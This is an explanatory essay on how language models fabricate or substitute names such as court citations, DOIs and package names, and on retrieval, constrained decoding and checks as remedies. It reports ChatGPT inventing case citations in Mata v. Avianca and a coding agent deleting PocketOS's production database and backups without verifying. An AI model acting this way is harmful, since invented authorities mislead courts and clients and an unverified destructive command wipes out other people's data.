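A citation to a court case or journal article identifies its source in several ways. A case citation gives the parties' names, a location in a printed series, and usually a court and a year. Each part has its own namespace, and some of these namespaces are much fuller than others, so an invented citation can pass an existence check on one part and fail on another.

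### Names and page numbers

One of the best-known invented citations is this one, which ChatGPT wrote for a New York lawyer:

Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

"F.3d" stands for the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. The citation points to page 1339 of volume 925 and to a 2019 decision by the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

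Court decisions are printed one after another in each reporter volume, so almost every page belongs to some case. If a model picks an existing volume and a page number in the usual range, the citation will nearly always point to a page of a real case. A stricter check would require a case to begin on that page. If decisions average ten pages, only about one page in ten would pass.

Pairs of party names are much sparser. A hundred thousand plausible names would form 10 billion ordered pairs. The free database CourtListener has more than 18 million citations, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Even if each belonged to a different pair of names, they would fill only about 0.2% of the possible pairs. (Some pairs are far from unique, since there must be many cases called United States v. Baker.)

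In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) created non-existent citations to test citation-checking systems. They changed the volume, series or page to implausible values, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", whose series does not exist. More plausible values would often have matched a real case.

### Where the invented citations led

The Varghese citation comes from Roberto Mata's injury lawsuit against the airline Avianca. His lawyer asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge Castel (2023) fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and traced where the invented citations led. The table lists the nine invented citations that gave a location in a printed series. Six of them appeared in the text ChatGPT wrote for the Varghese decision.

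| Citation from ChatGPT | Real decision at that location | Same court? | Begins on that page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varghese, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | J.D. v. Azar | no | no |
| Miller, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | Greenleaf v. Garlock | no | no |
| Petersen, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | United States v. ISS Marine Services | yes | yes |
| Holliday, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Gibbs v. Maxwell House | yes | yes |
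| General Wire Spring, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | United States v. Clerkley | no | no |
| Hyatt, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | two brief orders | yes | yes |
| Zaunbrecher, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | Witt v. Metropolitan Life | yes | no |
| Zicherman, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | Miccosukee Tribe v. United States | yes | no |
| BDC 56, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | In re 652 West 160th LLC | no | no |

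All nine locations belong to real decisions, so checking only the locations would have passed every citation. Checking the names would have caught most of them. For example, the Eleventh Circuit's clerk found no party called Varghese in any of its cases since 2010. The same answer therefore counts as a fabrication if someone checks the names, but as a substitution if they check only the location.

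ChatGPT evidently did not choose locations at random. The order gives the year of the real decision for eight of the nine, and all eight years match the invented citations. Volumes appear in date order, so a model could get the year right by learning which volumes go with which years. The court also matches in five cases, which is harder to explain by luck because there are 13 federal appeals courts alone. Perhaps the model had learned parts of real citations and attached new names to them.

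Two of the citations look like mixtures. Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines is a real Supreme Court case at 516 U.S. 217, and In re BDC 56 LLC is a real appeals case at 330 F.3d 111. In both, ChatGPT kept the case name and the volume number but changed the series and the page. Interference between parts of names should produce this kind of error, but two examples from one lawyer's research are only weak evidence of it.

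The question also made fabrication more likely. Avianca's lawyers pointed out that Mata's side had cited no existing authority for its argument about bankruptcy. If no such case exists, the only correct answer is to say so, however many cases the law reports contain.

Court orders and news reports have since repeated the Varghese citation many times. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases now represent such non-existent authorities. A model trained on this text may encounter Varghese more often than most real cases, and only the surrounding words would show that the case is invented.

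### Errors by court and by prominence

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of how well language models know American cases. They sampled 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where most federal cases begin, and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about them. On questions with a checkable answer, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These models are very old, but the pattern of their errors still helps to separate the effect of namespace size from that of exposure.

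| Model and question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, which court decided the case | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-4, who wrote the opinion | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4, what the citation is | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-4, what the citation is, with three worked examples | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| PaLM 2, what the citation is | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The error rate in the top row rises with the number of courts, but most of the gap of 34 percentage points between appeals and district cases comes from GPT-4 knowing less about district court cases. The question includes the case's citation, which shows the level of the court, so the model has to choose among one court, 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts. A random guess is wrong 92% of the time with 13 courts and 99% with 94. If GPT-4 guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, it lacked the answer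 for about 53% of appeals cases and 84% of district cases. The larger number of district courts would then explain fewer than four of the 34 points.

A short list of possible answers did not guarantee accuracy either. Little more than a hundred people have ever served on the Supreme Court, yet GPT-4 named the wrong author for 80% of the Court's cases. It got the citation wrong less often, although there are far more possible citations than justices. This may be because the model saw citations more often in training, since lawyers nearly always write a case's citation next to its name but add the author much less often.

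GPT-4's low error rate for district court citations is misleading because the model probably declined many of the questions, and Dahl and colleagues count "I don't know" as a non-error. They describe such answers as generally rare, but some of their results are hard to explain without them. GPT-3.5, for instance, gave wrong quotations for 23% of Supreme Court cases but for almost none of the lower-court cases. When the prompt included worked examples, it gave wrong quotations at every level of court.

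The comparison between appeals courts is evidence against a simple effect of size. The models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and its neighbours and handles the most cases, and worst on the D.C. Circuit, which hears far fewer. Dahl and colleagues balanced their sample across circuits, so a large court did not simply contribute more of its famous cases. But exposure does not fully explain the ranking, because lawyers generally consider the D.C. Circuit the most influential of these courts. The ranking also combines all the questions with checkable answers, most of which do not ask for a citation.

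Differences in prominence among Supreme Court cases are better evidence that exposure affects error rates. Dahl and colleagues measured prominence with PageRank, which ranks a case highly if many important cases cite it. Errors became less common as prominence rose, and for three of the four models they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. All these cases come from one court and one series of volumes, so the number of valid names cannot explain the difference. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones.

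When models named the wrong author of a judicial opinion, they tended to choose certain justices too often. Llama 2 did this with Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion. These errors resemble cases in which common facts overshadow rare ones.

### Choosing a case or recalling a particular one

A model that can choose which cases to cite can avoid the ones it does not know. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then checked the roughly 8,000 resulting citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match its location.

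In the drafting test, the GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. In Dahl and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 got 68% to 75% of citations wrong when it had to recall them for randomly chosen cases. The namespace was much the same in both studies, but the typical case that GPT-3.5 cited in the drafting test had been cited more than 500 times by other cases. By keeping to famous cases, the model in effect used a much smaller namespace.

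The rate of invention fell to 1.23% for early versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The rise does not seem to be explained by models citing more obscure cases. The GPT-4o models cited the least familiar cases, with a median as low as 105 citations, yet early versions had the lowest rate of invention. These results cover only the default models on free tiers, and stronger models have appeared since.

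*LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested language models with about 24,000 questions drawn from 1,000 US court opinions. Even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 when they had to recall particular citations without searching. This score doesn't measure how often models fabricate citations, since a model can also fail by naming a real case that the opinion did not cite.

*NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked every statute section they cited from memory. The 13 proprietary models and two DeepSeek models invented almost none. Some smaller open models invented many, including Qwen3-8B at 19.2% and GLM 5.3 Flash at 14.9%. A version of GLM 5.3 Flash with extra legal training still invented 11.1%.

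Of the 19,815 invented citations, 16,209 (82%) named a law that does not exist. The other 3,606 named a real law but a section it does not contain. Differences in occupancy could produce this split, because a guessed section number often matches a real section, while a made-up title seldom matches a real law. However, two small Nemotron models produced most of the non-existent laws, so the split may be due more to those models than to Thai law.

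In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a database before they answer, and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That rate includes false statements about real cases and laws, so it is not comparable with the rates of invented citations that Liu and colleagues reported.

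### PubMed IDs and DOIs

Journal articles also have both dense and sparse identifiers. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical articles, numbers its records almost consecutively, so nearly every number up to the latest belongs to an article. An invented number will usually lead to a real paper on an unrelated subject. A *DOI* (digital object identifier) consists of a prefix for the publisher and a suffix that the publisher chooses, as in 10.1038/d41586-026-00969-z. Most strings of this form are unregistered, so checking whether an identifier exists will catch far more invented DOIs than invented PubMed IDs.

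DOIs are denser in some ranges than in others. The medical journal *Cureus* forms its DOIs from its own name and a number, as in 10.7759/cureus.39238. If most numbers in that range are in use, changing a digit will usually lead to another article in the same journal. Models may also attach a real DOI from their training text to an invented article, just as ChatGPT attached real page numbers to invented cases. In either case, an invented article's DOI would work more often than we would expect from the small share of possible DOIs in use.

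Models also get some parts of a reference right more often than others. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that, when the cited work is real, the title is consistently the most accurate part and the DOI the least. Volume and page numbers are often wrong too. This resembles the gap between gene symbols and database codes, since a title describes the article and a DOI usually does not. Models also see titles more often than DOIs, because many reference lists leave out DOIs.

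The number of invented references a study reports therefore depends heavily on how it defines them. A study that counts every failed DOI will include many real articles cited with the wrong DOI. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examines papers on computing education, uses a much stricter rule. After a search found no matching title for 239 references, the researchers looked for those works by hand. They counted a reference as invented only if repeated searches found no such publication and some of its details were demonstrably false.

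### Citation counts as a measure of exposure

A citation count is one of the better measures of a model's exposure to a reference. Each citing article usually prints the author, journal, year and page together, so the count reflects how often those details have appeared side by side. The count can overstate exposure, because paywalled articles may be missing from the training data and some citations appear only after training ends.

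*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* reports that Niimi (2025) found a log-linear relationship between an article's citation count and the accuracy of a model's reference to it, so each tenfold increase in citations adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Niimi's result also suggests that models have memorised the references for articles above some citation count.

*GhostCite* (2026) had 13 models write citations in various research fields and found that between 14.23% and 94.93% were invented, depending on the model. As Kalai and Vempala noted, rarity alone cannot easily explain invented references, so limited memory and a tendency to answer rather than decline are more likely causes.

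Comparisons between topics are hard to interpret even for a single model. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote short reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which differ in how much research and public attention they have received. A topic with more research has more valid references, but people also write more about its best-known references. A difference between topics can therefore show only which influence is stronger.

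To separate the effect of citation count from that of field size or similar articles, researchers could choose articles with about 100 citations each from a large field and a small one, give a model the titles and ask for the rest of each citation. A higher error rate in the large field would suggest that its size or the presence of similar articles also matters. The same test would work for cases from the Ninth Circuit and a smaller court. In both tests, researchers should record where each wrong page number, PubMed ID or DOI leads.

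### What filings and published papers leave out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. Its total was 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

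The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. However, the third-quarter figure could rise if he finds more decisions from those months.

These counts do not give an error rate, which would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI and how many citations those filings contained. Charlotin also generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so the counts generally omit errors that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about.

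Fabricated cases are easier to notice than real cases that do not support the argument. A simple search will reveal the first kind, but, as Hicks points out, finding the second takes a careful reading. Suppose filings contain 50 citations to fabricated cases and 50 to real but irrelevant ones, and readers notice 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. Courts would then record 40 fabricated cases and 10 irrelevant ones, so fabrication would seem four times as common even though the true numbers are equal.

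Now suppose the namespace fills up so that half of the non-existent citations match real cases. Of the 100 bad citations, 25 are now fabrications and 75 are substitutions. Courts would record 20 of the fabrications and 15 of the substitutions, so the total would fall from 50 to 35. A count of noticed errors can therefore make a denser namespace look safer even if models make just as many mistakes.

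The recorded cases also depend on who files documents and what they can check. Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers, Stanford CIS found that the firms were overwhelmingly small or run by a single lawyer. The firm in the Avianca case had no account with either of the two main legal databases, and the service it used gave only limited access to federal cases.

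Published papers also contain invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *GhostCite* examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. About 1.07% of the papers, or roughly 600, had invalid citations, and the rate rose by 80.9% in 2025.

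If each of those 600 papers had only one invalid citation, about one citation in 3,600 would be invalid. The best model in the same study invented about one in seven when it wrote citations itself. Authors presumably take most of their references from other sources or correct them before publication, so the rate in published papers is a poor measure of how often models invent references. Reviewers probably remove relatively few invented references, since 76.7% of those in the *GhostCite* survey said they did not check references thoroughly.

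## Does looking names up remove the problem?

Most of the error rates so far come from models that wrote names from memory. A system with access to the official list can use it at three points. Before the model writes, a search program can fetch candidate names for it to choose from (*retrieval*). While the model writes, *restricted decoding can* block every token that would lead to a name outside the list. Afterwards, an existence check can reject any name that is not on the list.

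Suppose a visitor asks a model which bed holds the ferns. The answer is A7, but the model is about to write C4, which does not exist. Retrieval could add the entry "A7, the ferns" to the model's context. Restricted decoding would stop the model from writing "C", but it might then write A3, which holds the roses. An existence check would flag C4 and leave the visitor without an answer. Of the three, only retrieval adds information about what each name stands for, so only retrieval can correct a substitution.

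### Searching by closeness

Retrieval usually relies on *embeddings*. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The search program computes a vector for every entry in advance, then computes one for each question and returns the entries with the closest vectors. The older alternative is keyword search, which ranks entries by the words they share with the question.

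Near neighbours cause trouble here because their vectors are close to the right one. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, showed why the trouble grows with the collection. If each wrong entry independently has a probability f of being closer to the question than the right entry is, the chance that at least one of them comes out ahead is

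1 − (1 − f)^(n − 1)

If f is one in a million, this probability is 1% for a collection of 10,000 entries and 63% for one of a million. They also prove that, for random vectors, f falls as the number of dimensions rises.

Their main experiment began with 7,433 passages that answered real questions from the search engine Bing. They then added random passages from the same source until the collection held 8.8 million. A search scored 1 if it ranked the right passage first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and so on down to tenth place.

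| Passages | Keyword search | Embeddings | Embeddings trained on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 1 million | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 8.8 million | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Part of this decline is an artefact of incomplete labelling, since a larger collection also contains good answers that nobody marked as correct. Reimers and Gurevych therefore repeated the test, adding random strings of letters instead of real passages. With 100 million of these strings, the best embedding model still ranked one above the right passage for 7% of questions, while keyword search never did.

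One of their comparisons separates the effect of size from that of similarity. They tested an existing search system, DPR, which stores a title with each passage, by adding 100 million passages of gibberish. When the titles were also gibberish, a false passage outranked the right one for 0.5% of questions. When the titles came from real Wikipedia articles, this happened for 12.1% of questions. The collection was the same size both times, so the difference came from how plausible the names were.

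### Newer search systems

Embedding models have improved since 2020, but they still lose accuracy as collections grow. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) kept the same 32 questions and the 16 documents that answered them, and added other documents until the collection held 1,128. The share of the right documents that appeared among the top results fell from 100% to 75%. A model that can choose only from those results cannot find the right answer when the document containing it is missing, however good the model is at choosing.

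*FormBench* (2026) tested ten embedding models on patent passages, and all ten got worse as the number of irrelevant passages increased from about 23,000 to 749,000. The ranking score of OpenAI's large embedding model fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the score of a Qwen model with extra training on this kind of text fell from 0.75 to 0.51. In *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026), the strongest model's score for finding evidence in its top ten results fell from 0.93 to 0.68 as the collection grew from 64,000 tokens to 326 million.

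Keyword search can do even worse if the keywords appear in many documents. *Accelerating experimental spintronics research through context provisioning for LLM agents* (2026) searched a collection of physics papers that grew from 230 to 9,642. The success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.77 for embeddings and from 0.54 to 0.11 for keyword search. "Pt", the symbol for platinum, appears in about 40% of the papers, and this version of keyword search gave common words as much weight as rare ones. Searching PyPI for "django" would presumably have the same problem.

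Search is also less reliable for rare entities. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) used questions about things that share a name, each with enough detail to tell them apart. Every search system it tested was about twice as likely to fetch the wrong documents for the less popular things as for the most popular. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that retrieval alone does not close the gap between common and rare entities, because the search model also has trouble finding the rare ones.

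### Ten thousand distinct facts and forty similar ones

Similarity between entries can matter more than the number of entries. The clearest sign of this is in *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026). Zahn and Chana stored invented facts about drugs, each with a distinct combination of drug, target and test. A system with embedding search answered every test question correctly at all sizes from 10 to 10,000 facts. They then built a collection of 40 documents, in ten groups of four near-identical statements that differed in details such as the year of a trial. On this collection, embedding search ranked the right document first 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the four at random.

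The tests were small, with at most 30 questions for each size, but they suggest that the weak point is the search rather than the model that reads the results. When Zahn and Chana put 1,000 easily confused facts directly into the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly. A system can therefore make up for poor ranking by fetching more candidates, as long as the right one is among them.

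Even when a model can look names up, it has to use what the search returns. Small open models still invented some Rust packages after retrieval because they could give names that were not among the candidates, and legal research tools still made false statements about real cases. When models had to pick from retrieved SNOMED CT codes, they invented almost none, but most of their codes did not match the labels.

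### How much a fixed-size vector can represent

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit of a different kind. Suppose that for every possible group of k entries in a collection of n, some question should return exactly that group, and that each right entry must score at least 2γ higher than each wrong one. The vectors then need at least

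d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

dimensions, where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups. The reason is geometric. Questions that call for different groups need vectors at least 2γ apart, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many of them. For a million entries and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for groups of 100 and 3,296 for groups of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

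This limit matters little for looking up names, because a question about a name usually has one right answer. With k = 1, six dimensions satisfy the formula for all 928,990 projects on PyPI. The limit would matter more for requests that combine conditions and have many right answers, such as a list of every package that handles invoices and works with Django.

But existing embedding models fail long before they reach that limit. Weller and colleagues wrote short documents about what various people like and asked questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. With 46 documents, 12 dimensions are enough in principle, but the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the right documents in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. With 50,000 documents, the embedding models struggled to find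 20% of the right ones in their top 100, while keyword search was close to perfect.

Keyword search succeeded because the questions repeated the documents' exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms in the small version, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Somebody who knows part of a package's name is therefore better off with keywords, and somebody who can only describe what the package does needs embeddings. (Models that store several vectors per text did better than single-vector models on the original questions. *NeoMME* (2026) cites later proofs that some collections would need impossibly large single vectors but only a moderate number of small ones, at a higher cost in storage and computing.)

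### Looking up an exact key

If a question contains an exact identifier, a program can look it up without comparing similarity. A database stores each record under a key, such as the Ensembl code ENSG00000141510, and returns that record or nothing. Adding a million similar codes does not change the result. In Zahn and Chana's version, a small model extracts the subject and the property from the question, and a program looks up that pair. This gave the right answer in all their tests of up to 10,000 facts. On the 40 near-identical documents, adding key matching to embedding search raised accuracy from 20% to 100%. They suggest using embeddings by default and switching to keys when the top results are very similar to one another.

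*GeneGPT* (2023) applied the same idea to official databases. Its prompt contains instructions for querying the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information and a few worked examples. When the model writes the web address of a query followed by an arrow, a program pauses it, runs the query and inserts the reply before the model continues. To find the official symbol for an old gene name, the model makes one call to search for matching records and another to fetch the record. Two worked examples were enough for all the tasks. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) divides this work among several open-source models.

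Lookup of this kind probably explains why GPT-4o could match Ensembl codes to genes with web access but hardly ever without it. But lookup depends on the model writing a correct query, and *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) found that smaller models often built the web address wrongly or misread the reply. A malformed query fails visibly, but if a model guesses a code from memory and looks that up, the database will return a real record for the wrong gene.

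An exact lookup also works only if the model starts with a term that the database contains. Looking up "the gene behind that muscle disease" finds nothing, so the system has to search by words or meaning instead, and similar entries can again be mistaken for the right one.

### Restricting what a model can write

*PackMonitor* guarantees that a model names only packages on a given list. A parser scans the model's output for the command "pip install" inside a code block. Once the command appears, the system tracks which characters could still lead to a name on the list. If the list held only flask, flask-login and django, a model that had written "flask" could end the name there or continue with "-login", but not with "-invoice". Because models write tokens, which can contain several characters, the system checks every character of each possible next token. It gives zero probability to any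 token that would produce an unlisted name, and the model chooses among the rest.

The experiments used a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. Without any remedy, 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages that five open models recommended did not exist. The range was 3.3% to 5.9% with retrieval and 2.0% to 7.6% when the models checked their own answers. PackMonitor reduced the figure to zero for every model, but responses took 7% to 28% longer. A longer list adds little to this delay because the system prepares the list only once. Preparing three million names took 21 seconds, and loading the prepared list took a quarter of a second.

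The guarantee applies only to installation commands, so a model could still invent a package in an import statement or a requirements file. PackMonitor did not change the models' scores on a standard programming test, but this is unsurprising because the system acts only after "pip install", which such tests rarely require. The experiments did not measure whether the recommended packages were suitable.

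An example from PackMonitor shows how a model restricted to existing names can still choose the wrong package. A model that had to install Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google, suggested google-protobuf, which does not exist. The right package is called protobuf. If the model has already written "google-", the restriction can only steer it to another package whose name begins that way, so it cannot produce protobuf.

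### How a restriction distorts the choice

Ye, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*. In their example, a user wants soccer shoes from a shop that stocks soccer gloves, used soccer shoes and used shirts. The model's first word is "soccer" with probability 0.6 and "used" with probability 0.4. After "soccer", the probability of "shoes" is 0.9 and that of "gloves" is 0.1, but the shop has no product called "soccer shoes", so the restriction forces the model to write "gloves".

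| Product | Model's own probability | Rescaled to valid products | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| soccer gloves | 6% | 14% | 60% |
| used soccer shoes | 32.4% | 76% | 36% |
| used shirts | 4% | 9% | 4% |

The model gave used soccer shoes more than five times the probability of soccer gloves, but under the restriction it chooses the gloves most often. Ye and colleagues prove that the possible distortion grows with the probability the model gives to names outside the list. The distortion can therefore be greatest when the model would otherwise have fabricated a name.

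Their solution is to generate a draft under the restriction and keep it with a probability equal to the share of the model's own probability that the restriction allowed along the way. In this example, that probability is 0.1 for the gloves and 0.9 for the used shoes, which restores the proportions in the middle column.

The ordinary restriction barely helped a model fine-tuned to match each mention in a text to one of 5.9 million Wikipedia titles. It raised the model's score from 0.764 to 0.768, while the corrected method raised it to 0.800. A small Llama model without such training gained much more on a list of 4.6 million entities, scoring 0.34 with no restriction, 0.60 with the ordinary one and 0.74 with the corrected method. It had probably been writing many names in slightly the wrong form, which a restriction can fix.

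### How many invalid answers become right ones

In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) asked models to sort short texts into categories, with and without a restriction to the official labels. When Qwen3-1.7B sorted customers' questions to a bank without the restriction, 93.4% of its answers were not on the list of labels, and 4.8% were right. With the restriction, 24.8% were right. The gain of 20 points is about a fifth of the invalid answers, so by this estimate the restriction turned roughly four-fifths of them into valid but wrong answers.

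In the six tests where Qwen3-1.7B or Mistral 7B gave more than 10% invalid answers, the restriction corrected between 4% and 28% of those answers, assuming it did not change answers that were already valid. The prompts in these tests listed all the labels, so the models only had to choose one. The share corrected should be lower when a model has to recall an obscure name from memory. The restriction lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one test from 72.4% to 63.0%, perhaps because of the distortion that Ye and colleagues describe.

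The most extreme result comes from the 74,719 diagnosis codes in the 2026 American version of ICD-10. With the restriction, every answer was a real code, but none was correct. Accuracy was also zero without the restriction, and Xu and Bouyarmane attribute the failure to the model's lack of knowledge. Users have less reason to doubt a wrong code that exists than one that is obviously invented.

Long lists also create practical difficulties. Xu and Bouyarmane report that OpenAI's service accepted at most 1,000 allowed values and that Google's failed at about 120. Both limits are far too low for a software registry. Their own method prepares a list of 100,000 names in 67 milliseconds, and the time it takes for each further token does not depend on the length of the list. Handling a long list is thus becoming a minor problem, but a longer list still gives the model more wrong names to choose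 from.

### Checking a finished name

The effect of an existence check depends on what the system does when a name fails. If it withholds the name, a fabrication becomes a missing answer. If it has the model try again until a name passes, the model will often produce a substitution. In the shop example, retrying would produce the rescaled probabilities in the table's middle column. This avoids the distortion of an ordinary restriction, but it would still return soccer gloves 14% of the time.

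Low occupancy lets a check catch more wrong guesses, and it also makes a retry less likely to pass by luck. If a model guesses evenly among the plausible strings, and a fraction p of them are valid names, it needs 1/p attempts on average to hit one. When p = 0.9, the average is 1.1 attempts, so a system that retries will almost immediately accept a wrong name. When p = 0.001, the average is 1,000 attempts, so a system with a limit of three will nearly always give up, which is better than accepting a wrong name. Xu and Bouyarmane gave a model three unrestricted attempts to write the name of an invented software tool, and it never produced a valid one.

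A stricter check fetches the record behind the name and compares it with the rest of the answer. For example, the citation "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339" leads to a real decision, but its title is J.D. v. Azar. This check catches substitutions as well as fabrications, even in a full namespace, but it requires the answer to include a description to compare with the record, which a bare code or package name does not provide.

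### When the list itself changes

Restrictions and checks both depend on a complete, current list of names. PyPI now shows 928,990 projects, so PackMonitor's list of 706,618 could be missing more than 200,000 of them. A model restricted to that list cannot recommend the missing packages, even when it would otherwise have named them correctly, and may offer an older package with a similar name instead. An old list also allows packages that the registry has since deleted. *PackMonitor* recommends refreshing the list regularly.

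Refreshing the list carries a risk if anyone can add names to the registry. Attackers have registered some of the names that models tend to invent, and a list updated after such a registration allows a name that the old list blocked. The model can then recommend malware, even though its fabrication rate is still zero.

An organisation can avoid this by using a shorter list of packages it has reviewed, which PackMonitor also supports. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes a similar use in recommendation systems, where the allowed list leaves out items that exist but are too old to show. Admitting new names only after a waiting period would take less work. This would give people time to report malicious packages, but it would also exclude every legitimate package still in its waiting period.

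## What should be expected of agents that act on names?

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out its instructions and returns the results. When an agent writes a name, the name selects something, such as a tool, file, package, account or web address. Suppose an agent that controls a botanical garden's sprinklers has to water the ferns in bed A7. If it writes C4, which does not exist, the sprinkler system can return an error and the agent can try again. If it writes A3, which is the rose bed, the system waters the roses and reports success.

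For an agent, a substitution is therefore often worse than a fabrication. The main exception is a namespace where anyone can register names, because a stranger may have registered the invented name. People may also notice the mistake too late. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) points out that agents install packages without human review and often hold more credentials than a typical developer's set-up.

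### Twenty names in one task

Suppose a task requires 20 names, and an agent has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one error is about 64%.

If the agent looks up the right name whenever the system immediately rejects a wrong one, only the wrong names that the system accepts remain as errors. If the system rejects 90% of wrong names, the error rate per name drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one error in the 20-name task is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%.

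| Wrong names rejected | Remaining errors per name | Chance of at least one error in 20 names |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 60% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 40% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 1% |

Failure messages, like existence checks, help a great deal in a sparse namespace and hardly at all in a full one. They also help much less if the agent guesses again instead of looking the name up.

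Errors probably cluster, because an agent that doesn't know a library will get several of the library's names wrong. At the same average error rate, clustering would concentrate the errors in fewer tasks.

Failure messages can also be hard to recognise. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools that run on servers. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and called many of their tools. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of the 5,983 results without an error flag (59%) as describing an error. An agent can still read these results, but the text may not explain the failure. One search tool returned only "error: job". Many popular servers require authorisation that the automated tests lacked, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

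### A full table and a long random identifier

Suppose a company stores 9,500 customer records under numbers from 0000 to 9999, and an agent uses the wrong number when changing a customer's address. About 95% of wrong numbers belong to another customer, so most such mistakes would silently change somebody else's address. Only about 5% would produce an error message.

If each record instead has an identifier with 122 random bits, as in a version 4 UUID, there are about 5 × 10^36 possible identifiers. An identifier that is wrongly guessed, or miscopied by one character, will then almost always match no record. The agent is no more likely to know the right identifier and has practically no chance of guessing it, but such errors now stop the task instead of damaging other records.

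Long identifiers offer no protection when an agent copies a valid one and uses it for the wrong action. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent's command contained the long identifier of a real storage volume. The hosting company, Railway, required no confirmation and did not check which environment the command would affect. The backups were on the same volume, so the command deleted them too.

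Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* quotes the agent as later explaining that it had "guessed instead of verifying", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Nothing stopped the deletion, which took nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway eventually restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

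### More tools or more similar tools?

To use a tool, an agent writes the tool's name and *parameters*, which are the values the tool needs, such as a date or a file name. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models each lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy when the number of tools rose from 10 to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right tool 98.4% of the time with 10 tools and 88.2% of the time with 100.

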